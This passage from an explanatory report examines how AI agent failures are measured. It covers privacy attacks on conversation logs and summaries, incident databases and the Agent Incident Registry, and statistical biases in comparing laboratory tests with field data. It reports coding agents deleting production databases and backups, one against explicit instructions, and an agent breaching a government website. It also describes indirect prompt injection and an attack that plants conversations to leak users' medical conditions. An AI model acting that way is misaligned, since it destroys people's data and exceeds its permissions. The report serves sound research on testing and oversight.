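| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

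The result for country is strong, though most Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese. The result for age is barely better than the simpler model's. When the model's prediction settled on the correct country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of a user's history.

Llama's accuracy varied between groups. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, labelling 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed 95% of Indian users correctly, compared with 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis, many of whom it took for Americans or Britons. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. Zaman and Garimella found four recurring stereotypes in the model's explanations for its guesses: it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people.

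Guessing that someone is a man in India doesn't identify him, and the study didn't try to identify anyone. But it shows that deleting what people say about themselves still leaves plenty of information about them. A stronger model might infer more. However, the participants were recruited through an online work platform, and their traits may be easier to infer than most people's because they are younger and more comfortable with technology.

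These errors could also distort research on agent failures. If an analyst used a model to fill in missing genders and then checked whether agents fail women more often, the analyst would count many women in technical jobs as men.

### Attacks on summaries

Aggregated summaries contain far less text than a de-identified log, but they can also leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack by an outsider who knows a few facts about a person, adds their own conversations to the pool being summarised, and reads the published summaries. The researchers tested it on a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, using public chats mixed with invented medical ones. In samples of about 1,000 chats, the attack recovered the target's medical condition in up to 65% of cases, depending on which models wrote the summaries. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always correct.

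Larger samples protected people better. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five of the target's symptoms succeeded 26% of the time in samples of 1,000 chats and 2% of the time in samples of 100,000. The researchers still consider 2% a serious breach, because those people's conditions leaked with certainty. They also found that language model audits of the summaries, which Clio uses, missed major leaks.

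In a different test, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers. The specialists could not identify any user. Anthropic also considered attackers who plant conversations, and judged the risk minor because it announces the sampling period only after a study and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Staff also review the output.

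*CLIOPATRA* disputes this because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. One of its three authors also worked on Urania, and the paper argues for the kind of formal guarantees Urania provides. The two tests don't contradict each other, because the Imperial team looked for people in existing data, while the attack changed the data going in. The risk is probably small for an ordinary user in a sample of 250,000. Someone an attacker has targeted has more reason to worry, and no published test has measured that risk on the live system.

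### Who should see the traces

Anthropic itself argues for wider access, because outsiders otherwise have to rely on the companies' own analyses or on unrepresentative public datasets. The case is stronger for agent failures, because finding the cause of a failure like the double booking requires the full trace, which Anthropic's pilot did not provide.

On the other side, Zaman and Garimella argue that holders of conversation records can't assume a redacted release is harmless. They accept sharing with safeguards: secure environments that the data can't leave, contracts that forbid re-identification and profiling, and repeated checks on what a model can infer. Much of the apparent conflict is therefore about public release, and the main arrangements address different concerns.

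| Arrangement | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Users consent to share sessions | People decide about their own data, and others can recheck the research | Volunteers differ from other users, and few can foresee what a model will infer |
| Controlled access to full traces | Researchers can study rare failures and check a grader's labels | The provider may choose who gets in, and outsiders can't repeat the work |
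| Provider runs outsiders' questions | Researchers choose the questions without seeing private text | Minimums hide rare failures, and wording errors are hard to catch |
| Differential privacy | Limits what published results reveal, even to an attacker who plants data | Small counts drown in noise, and staff can still misuse the raw data |

Controlled access with strict publication rules looks the most promising for rare failures. Researchers could read the 15 failed bookings inside a secure environment, work out the cause, and publish a test that reproduces the failure with invented details. The business customers whose agents produce many of the traces would have to agree to give outsiders this access.

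Consent is also incomplete because conversations often concern other people. The traveller who booked a flight to Paris could agree to share her session, but it also includes the name of the hospital where her brother was having his operation, and nobody would have asked for his consent.

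## How incidents reach public databases

Companies keep most traces private, so much of what outsiders know about serious agent failures comes from public incident databases, which are built mainly from news reports. Dramatic failures pass the six filters in Mengesha and colleagues' funnel far more easily than dull ones.

### Six filters

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform whose customers depend on that live data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the database and every backup, causing a 30-hour outage. For comparison, a hypothetical agent that compiles a weekly sales report subtracts some refunds twice, so its totals are 2% too low.

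Someone must first notice the incident. A deleted database stops the business at once, but a total that is 2% too low looks normal. Someone must then recognise the problem as an AI failure. The agent's log probably contains the deletion command, whereas a manager who spots the wrong total may blame the accounts team. Someone must also record the incident. An outage usually leads to a written investigation, while an analyst who finds the error in the total will probably correct it and move on.

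The record must then reach someone who reports it. A company that has lost its data may prefer to keep quiet, but customers who can't open their accounts may complain in public. Few people outside the company would hear about the refunds. Next, the report has to enter the database, either because a volunteer submits it or because a news service picks it up.

Finally, the event has to fit the database's scope. Lost data counts as damage to property. A slightly wrong report from an agent may not qualify, because *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors that an incorrect chatbot answer is usually not an incident if nobody relied on it.

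The rates below are guesses that illustrate the arithmetic. Each rate is the share of failures that pass a filter, counting only failures that passed all the earlier ones.

| Filter | Deleted database | Slightly wrong weekly report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 10% |
| Attribution | 90% | 50% |
| Recording | 90% | 20% |
| Disclosure | 20% | 1% |
| Capture | 50% | 10% |
| Scope | 90% | 20% |
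| All six | 7.3% | 0.0002% |

At these rates, 100 deleted databases would produce about seven entries, and a million reports that miscount refunds would produce two. A reader of the database would conclude that agents delete databases more often than they miscount refunds, although the miscounts were 10,000 times as common. Better disclosure alone wouldn't fix this, because even if people disclosed every recorded miscount, only 200 in a million would reach the database.

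Mengesha and colleagues expect that a harm is most likely to enter a public database if it is sudden, novel, clearly due to AI, and affects vocal, well-resourced English speakers. They expect slow, diffuse or hard-to-attribute harms to be the least likely to enter. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a case in which Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who later recovered them. Baude's prominence probably helped the case reach the monitor, since a less prominent user's loss would probably not have made the news.

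### Volunteers and editors

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to find and submit reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article and send it in, though some also use keyword alerts and searches.

An editor then decides whether the article describes a specific event, whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system, and whether the harm is more than an ordinary inconvenience. The database records allegations, and its editors don't investigate whether they are true.

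It also accepts near harm, but only when something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. By the same reasoning, an agent's attempt to delete a database would count as near harm if an engineer stopped it just in time, but not if a permission rule blocked it. A laboratory test may count both as attempted deletions, so the incident database could miss many of the events the test was built to produce.

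An incident is the editors' short account of an event, with one or more source documents, called reports, attached. If PocketOS's customers sued months after the outage, the editors should attach the news of the lawsuit to the existing incident. But they may also keep one entry for a whole campaign, such as a series of scams, alongside entries for individual events within it, in which case adding up the entries would count some events twice.

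A small group of editors can also change the composition of the database by choosing what to research. From May to July 2026, they added 148 incidents. At least 13 had Kosovo in the title, because Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, had noticed AI-generated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Only 11 fell into the category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those involved criminals using AI rather than an agent failing on its own. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The research preserved local cases that the international press had largely ignored, so it may have made the database more complete but its counts harder to compare.

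Incidents can also enter the database years after they happen. The same batch includes a February 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts, and counting incidents by the date editors added them would place it more than three years late.

### News clusters and language models

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automates most of this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly follow. The models then classify each article, and the event is given the label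 most common among its articles.

About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day. The OECD reports in one place that about 10 a day are classified as incidents or hazards, and in another that 30 are.

Before adding an entry, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and uses a model to decide whether the new event belongs with any of them. New articles can be added to an entry for four days. The OECD acknowledges that the system will probably treat later articles as separate events. News of a lawsuit filed two months after an agent deleted a database could therefore create a second entry for the same deletion.

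The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes an older classifier, used before November 2024. In tests, 89% of the examples it labelled as incidents were incidents, and it found 90% of the incidents. It identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time. The 89% doesn't apply to daily news, because the test set contained 245 incidents and only 94 non-incidents, while most AI news describes no incident. The OECD's description of the newer process gives no comparable accuracy figures. The OECD has begun relabelling older entries with the new method, so a trend that crosses November 2024 may also reflect how much of the relabelling was done.

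Because the monitor includes hazards, it covers much more than failures. Entries from November 2026 include a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, Norwegian limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. These entries may help a policymaker track public concern, but none describes an agent doing a task badly.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
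|---|---|---|
| Source | Articles and other documents that people submit | News clusters from Event Registry |
| Who decides what belongs | Human editors | Language models |
| What it covers | Alleged harm and near harm | Harm and plausible future harm |
| Treatment of later coverage | Editors add it to the existing incident | After four days, it will probably become a separate entry |
| Size when Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
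| Most recent size | Incident numbers up to at least 1836 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, in November 2026 |

The figure of 1836, from the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page, is an incident number rather than a count. The total number of incidents may be somewhat lower because editors retire the numbers of merged duplicates.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much a count depends on the choice of database. They looked for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and articles about general patterns, they were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

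The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 12 summarised widespread problems, and the researchers' software estimated that together they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Two entries accounted for almost all of that total. A single entry in this database can therefore represent tens of thousands of cases, unlike in the OECD monitor, where many entries can describe the same event.

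### What researchers have learned from news reports

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, with their 4,743 reports. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58. The number of reports is a better guide to public interest than to the amount of harm. The database currently lists four reports about an OpenAI agent deleting a software engineer's production database, and 45 about OpenAI's failure to alert Canadian police about a user who later became the suspect in a school shooting.

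Richards, Benn and Zilka accept the criticism that news reports usually contain too little technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. The database's team tried to fill this gap by collecting official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Some self-driving car crashes are better documented because regulators investigate them and publish their findings, but most agent failures get no comparable investigation. One researcher used regulators' reports on the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car to identify 24 separate sources of risk.

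The three researchers argue that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to harm. They found, for example, that incidents with an identifiable company behind them did not reliably lead to more accountability. This is a reasonable use of the data, since news reports record public reaction directly.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, another public repository, and 47 from the AI Incident Database, so the OECD's choices largely determined the sample. Jiao and colleagues linked harm more often to misuse, weak governance and the setting in which people used a system than to defects in the model. They conclude that tests of models alone can't anticipate the kinds of harm most often documented for children.

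The conclusion is plausible, but news reports may exaggerate the pattern. Journalists can easily see that a school let an AI system trigger an armed police response, but they can rarely see what happened inside the model. The labelling was also uncertain. When two people independently labelled a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on the type of failure scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By the usual convention, that score supports only tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failure types provisional.

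Trends in media coverage are also hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage, some are losing it, and others get occasional bursts. A theme's share can shrink while the harm grows, if journalists lose interest or another theme grows faster. The OECD also notes on its monitor that incidents have recently received more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news. Neither figure is a failure rate, because neither is adjusted for how often people used the systems.

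### A registry for agent failures

General databases often omit facts that matter for testing agents, such as whether the agent acted on its own and what triggered the failure. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a catalogue that records these facts. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads for which they could not retrieve supporting evidence.

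The registry separates realised harm, in which someone actually suffered a consequence, from a weakness that somebody only demonstrated. The July 2025 incident on the software platform Replit counts as realised harm because a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability, counts as demonstrated because no source documents harm to a customer.

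Kumar and colleagues also recorded how each event became public.

| Route to disclosure | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: no attacker triggered it | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: a weakness in a released product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

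The overall share of 38% depends mostly on how many records came by each route. If researchers had published twice as many weaknesses and demonstrations, with the same outcomes, it would have fallen to 24% (189 of 772) with no change in how agents behaved. The 95% for safety failures can't be read as the share of all agent mistakes that cause harm, because people rarely have a reason to publish harmless ones.

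Three demonstrations did cause actual harm. In one of them, the researchers' own test ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

Kumar and colleagues based most of their analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system, such as one built on a language model, itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. One security research website, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. The share with realised harm rises to 31% (81 of 261) without that site and to 40% (67 of 166) without the ten largest sources. Agents could therefore look more harmful in the registry because one publisher stopped writing.

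Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest could have affected which events they collected and how they labelled them. One person made or settled the original labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see those labels, so the check doesn't test whether two people working separately would agree. The team has prepared the data and code for others to audit, and plans a correction process independent of the employer.

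Their interpretation is more cautious than a sales pitch would be. They state repeatedly that the registry can't measure deployment risk or rank vendors.

### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

The registry groups agents by how much they did without human approval in the recorded event. Realised harm appears in 8% of records for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval for important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Readers could easily take this as evidence that more autonomy makes agents more dangerous.

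The next table groups the four routes into field events (attacks in the wild and safety failures) and researchers' findings (responsible disclosures and demonstrations).

| Autonomy | Field events with realised harm | Researchers' findings with realised harm | All records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Approval needed | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
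| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

At every level of autonomy, most field events involved harm and almost no researchers' findings did. The main difference between levels is the mix of the two. Researchers' findings make up 92% of the records for assistants but only 44% of those for fully autonomous agents. That shift alone would make the overall share of records involving harm rise with autonomy.

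When Kumar and colleagues used the full catalogue and gave every autonomy level the same mix of routes, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The steady rise disappears, but this doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If more autonomous agents cause more accidents, more of their records will be field events, and equalising the routes would hide part of that effect. The group that needed approval also has only two field events, too few for a useful comparison.

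The registry has no exposure data either, and an agent that asks for approval may do different work from one that runs unattended overnight.

### Comparing a benchmark with the registry

Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to check what the InjecAgent benchmark leaves out. InjecAgent tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use. In every case, the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's response.

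The team matched these cases to the registry's 12 kinds of system, or "surfaces". The cases covered three surfaces, with 434 matched to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. None matched systems such as agent memory or teams of several agents. The count of three surfaces depends on judgement, because InjecAgent runs its cases in a general-purpose test program, which the team chose not to count as a fourth.

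The absence of failures that occur without an attacker is a more important gap. The registry contains 92 of these, including destructive commands, unrequested publication and accidents with physical machines. An agent that passed every InjecAgent case might still delete a database by misunderstanding a routine task. The double booking after a timeout also needs no attacker. Tests of such failures have to change conditions such as the workload, the agent's permissions or its chances to recover, as the perturbation tests described earlier do.

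InjecAgent is designed to test one kind of attack, so this gap isn't a flaw in the benchmark. The gap becomes a problem if a company uses a good score as evidence that its agent is safe in general.

A biased collection can reveal such a gap because one well-documented event is enough to prove that a kind of failure happens. Ninety-two records are stronger evidence, even with selection bias. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of unrecorded failures and the number of tasks that agents attempted, and the registry has neither. A failure's absence from the registry also doesn't prove that it never happens in real use, because failures like the wrong weekly report rarely become public.

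The counts are also a poor guide to how many tests to write for each type of failure. A new benchmark built in proportion to the registry's records would give 19% of its cases to failures without an attacker (92 of 487 records), and that share would change whenever a security researcher published another batch of findings. Testers can use the records to decide which situations to include, but they need other evidence to decide how much weight to give each one.

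Even a registry designed for agents lacks many details a tester would want. In 390 of its 487 records, the sources don't report whether safeguards worked, and every record lists the agent's access to tools as "unknown". A tester who wanted to recreate the Replit deletion would have to guess which permissions the agent had.

### Legal duties to report

A legal duty to report incidents could reduce the dependence on journalists and volunteers. But existing laws cover only a small part of AI use, and Mengesha and colleagues found that none requires the authorities to publish the reports.

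| Law | Who must report | What they report | To whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | August 2026 in the original Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
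| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities | January 2027 |

The New York duty is not yet in force. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk systems, for many systems until as late as December 2027. Where a postponement applies, Article 73 doesn't yet require companies to report incidents involving those systems.

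Reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, and the Act doesn't require anyone to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the Act's definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would consider serious. They don't expect current or forthcoming rules to add much to public incident data.

As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reporting of AI incidents. Australia may become one. According to a November entry in the OECD monitor, the country's prime minister announced an AI safety regulator that would require rapid incident reporting, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

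Current laws probably don't require companies to report either of the failures at the start of this section. A coding agent at a rental software company is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, and the loss of one company's data falls well short of a catastrophe. The agent that miscounted refunds is even further from the reporting threshold. Disclosure of ordinary agent failures still depends on whether the company, its customers or a journalist decides to talk about them.

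## How selection distorts a comparison between laboratory and field

A dataset can misrepresent agent failures even if every record in it is accurate, because what it contains depends largely on who notices a failure and decides to talk about it. An analyst who compares it with a laboratory test may reject a good test or trust a bad one. Similar errors arise with a provider's logs because of how analysts sample and label sessions and what users do while an agent works. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

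### Skewed shares

Let p_i be the share of all field failures that belong to kind i, and s_i the inclusion probability for that kind. A fraction p_i × s_i of all failures then belongs to kind i and reaches the dataset. Dividing this by the total fraction that reaches the dataset gives q_i, the share of records that belong to kind i:

q_i = p_i s_i / Σ p_j s_j

Suppose agents make 2,000 silent errors and 1,000 visible errors, and take 10 destructive actions, such as deleting a database. The last two columns show the mix of failures that each of two laboratory tests produces.

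| Kind of failure | True number | Inclusion probability | Expected records | True share | Share of records | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 66.4% | 16.7% | 20% | 66% |
| Visible error | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 33.2% | 41.7% | 40% | 33% |
| Destructive action | 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.3% | 41.7% | 40% | 1% |

An analyst with only the 12 records would prefer Test A, because its mix of failures closely resembles the mix in the records, but Test B's mix is much closer to what happens in the field. A company might still have good reason to run Test A, since one deleted database can do more harm than hundreds of small errors. However, the records are not evidence that Test A predicts how often each kind of failure occurs.

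Only the ratios between inclusion probabilities affect the shares. Doubling every probability would produce 24 records instead of 12, in the same proportions. Chance also matters with only 12 records. If two silent errors are expected, about one such dataset in seven would contain none.

Statisticians call q a weighted distribution. According to *On Size Biased Kumaraswamy Distribution* (2016), Ronald Fisher introduced the idea to model the bias from how researchers find their cases, and C. R. Rao later turned it into a general theory. *How to detect a biased sample using the Renyi divergence measure?* (2026) notes that the theory also covers events that nobody can observe. For those events, s is zero, so collecting more records of the same type will never reveal them.

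A trend in one kind of failure may be more trustworthy than the shares. If silent errors double and each still has a 0.1% chance of being recorded, the expected number of records also doubles, from two to four. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare two periods because stable biases cancel out. But the records would also double if the number of errors stayed constant and journalists reported them twice as often. The mix of sources can also change, as it does from year to year in Kumar and colleagues' registry.

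### Faults that testing removes

A company that finds a fault in testing will usually try to fix it before release. If an agent has 100 faults and engineers repair the 90 that a test catches, users encounter only the ten that the test missed. An analyst who checks how many of the field faults the test had caught will find none, so the test will look useless even though it led to the removal of 90% of the faults.

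Let c be the share of faults that the test catches and f the share of those that engineers fix. Of the faults that remain in the field, the test had caught this share:

c(1 − f) / (1 − cf)

If a test catches 90 of an agent's 100 faults and engineers fix nothing, the share of remaining faults that the test had caught is 90%. If they fix 80% of what the test caught, 72 faults disappear and 28 remain, of which the test had caught 18, or 64%. If they fix everything it caught, the share is zero. The share would also be zero for a test that caught only 50 faults if engineers fixed all 50. The number of remaining faults, 10 with the first test and 50 with the second, distinguishes the two tests only if the analyst knows that both agents started with about 100.

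Medical risk scores have this problem too. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that a score's observed performance can decay once doctors act on it, particularly if the treatment works, because some of the predicted illnesses no longer happen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes the opposite danger, that a model can keep predicting well while its use does harm. Similarly, if a company takes away an agent's tools after a bad test result, the agent may fail because it lacks those tools, which would make the test seem accurate.

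One remedy in the 2020 paper is a hold-out set, a group of cases in which nobody acts on the score. Releasing an agent with a known dangerous fault would be irresponsible, but companies sometimes release agents with faults they consider minor, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting. Such cases can show whether a test's warnings come true, but they are a biased sample because companies are more likely to leave a fault in place when they expect it to do little damage.

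### Errors by the grader

Even with a complete set of sessions, someone has to decide which ones failed, and at this scale that is usually a grader. Its sensitivity is the share of failed sessions it flags, and its specificity is the share of successful sessions it does not flag. If 100 of 100,000 sessions failed, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would flag 90 of the failures, but also 999 of the 99,900 successes. The measured failure rate would be about 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%, and only about 8% of the flagged sessions would be real failures.

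Writing θ for the true failure rate, the general relationship is:

measured rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders.

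The grader's error depends on how common failures are, so using the same grader in the laboratory and the field doesn't solve the problem. This grader overstates failure rates below about 9% and understates those above it; *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same kind of crossover. If an agent fails 30% of the tasks in a hard laboratory test, the measured rate is 27.7%. The true laboratory rate is 300 times the true field rate of 0.1%, but the measured laboratory rate is only about 25 times the measured field rate.

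MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses AI graders to look for problems such as false claims and mishandled student safety. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that only 24 of the graders' 4,002 flags on a set of synthetic test cases were correct. In six months of evaluations, a second model failed to corroborate 94% of 140,000 reported failures. The first model wasn't necessarily wrong each time, but most of its flags weren't reproducible. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Anyone comparing field data from before and after the upgrade could have mistaken the change in the grader for a drop in the tools' accuracy.

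The team changed models, rewrote instructions and, for most graders, required several runs to agree before raising a flag. Correct flags rose to 43 out of 88. But some of the new instructions require the grader to pass any judgement call, so "failure" now has a narrower meaning. The new graders caught all 570 extreme failures written to test them, but this is little evidence of how many borderline failures they miss. A laboratory test that counts borderline failures would no longer measure the same thing as these graders.

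An ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand had the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 automatically generated conversations. The system's automatic quality gate had flagged none of the conversations. In a larger set of 220, the grader had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring form had no category for errors in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so it filed nearly all of those under "brand voice", and the gate didn't read the scores anyway. The formula can't correct a measurement like this, because a gate that never raises a flag has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, which makes the correction divide zero by zero.

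### When the correction fails

The correction is also fragile when failures are rare. Suppose the grader's specificity is 99%. If the analyst estimates it at 99.2%, the corrected rate in the example is 0.32%, more than three times the true rate. If the estimate is 98.9%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 successful sessions with reliable human labels. For one catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendations, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

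Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator, Youden's J, before trusting the result. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is no better than chance. When J is small, the correction magnifies every error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. J can also differ between the things being compared. On a set of biology exam questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one case, applying shared error rates to both models led to a corrected comparison that confidently favoured the worse model. An analyst who measures a grader's accuracy on laboratory runs and applies it to field sessions risks the same error.

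Long sessions are a likely reason for such a mismatch. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of agents that operate websites. Three graders recognised 84–88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18–48% in the longest. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis, and they don't attribute the drop to length alone. They also derive how far the corrected rate will be off with a large sample:

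error = [θ × (field sensitivity − lab sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (lab specificity − field specificity)] / (lab sensitivity + lab specificity − 1)

If the grader's specificity is 99% in the laboratory but 98% on longer field sessions, and everything else is as before, correcting with the laboratory figure gives a failure rate of 1.22%, about twelve times the true rate of 0.1%.

As a remedy, Ameur and colleagues prefer a random audit, in which people label some of the sessions and the analyst knows each session's chance of selection. In the example, people could read all 1,089 flagged sessions and a random 1% of the rest, counting each failure in that 1% as 100. On average, this gives the right answer whatever the grader's error rates. In a partly synthetic test with four agents, random audits kept the error below 0.3 percentage points, while the standard correction was off by as much as 24.5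 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts.

Even then, the rate of rare failures is hard to estimate. In the example, only ten failures are hidden among the 98,911 unflagged sessions, and a 1% sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time, giving an estimate of 0.09%. If the sample contained one of them, the estimate would rise to 0.19%.

### Sessions, calls and tasks

A failure rate also depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose 1,000 sessions have 5 tool calls each and 100 sessions have 200 each. The long sessions make up 9% of all sessions but 80% of the 25,000 calls. If 5% of the short sessions and 30% of the long ones fail, the same records support three different rates:

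| What the analyst does | Result |
|---|---|
| Picks sessions at random and checks whether each failed | 7.3% |
| Picks calls at random and checks whether the session around each one failed | 25% |
| Picks calls at random and checks whether the call itself was the mistake, assuming one mistake per failed session | 0.32% |

A correct laboratory prediction of a 7.3% failure rate per task would seem far too low compared with the second figure and far too high compared with the third.

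*Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) explains the effect with students at lunch. Asking every student how many people sat at their table gives a higher average than counting people table by table, because a table of six is counted six times and a table of one only once. Nobody reports an empty table. Similarly, a sample of tool calls can't include a session in which the agent never made a call, perhaps because it crashed at the start.

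An analyst can correct for this by weighting each sampled call by one divided by the number of calls in its session. To do that, the analyst must know which calls belong to the same session, and Anthropic often can't tell for its API data.

Sessions may not be independent of each other either. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on 400 programming tasks, ten from each of 40 code projects. Tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between the agents in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each project as a unit reduced this to 3.5%.

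Combining easy and hard tasks can also make a test seem more predictive than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores differences between runs and always assigns a 10% risk of failure to the first task and 90% to the second has an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Within either task, the predictor scores 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

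In the larger datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the combined score came from different combinations of model and task. A predictor based only on the difficulty of each combination scored 0.945. A laboratory test with a similar score may therefore help people decide which tasks to give an agent without predicting which attempts at a task will fail.

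### Noisy measures

Many comparisons ask whether agents that fail more often in the laboratory also fail more often in the field. Chance variation and labelling mistakes weaken that correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation between agents that reflects real differences. Independent noise spreads the measured values out without making the two measures rise and fall together any more than before. Since a correlation divides this shared variation by the spread of each measure, it shrinks:

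observed correlation = true correlation × √(lab reliability × field reliability)

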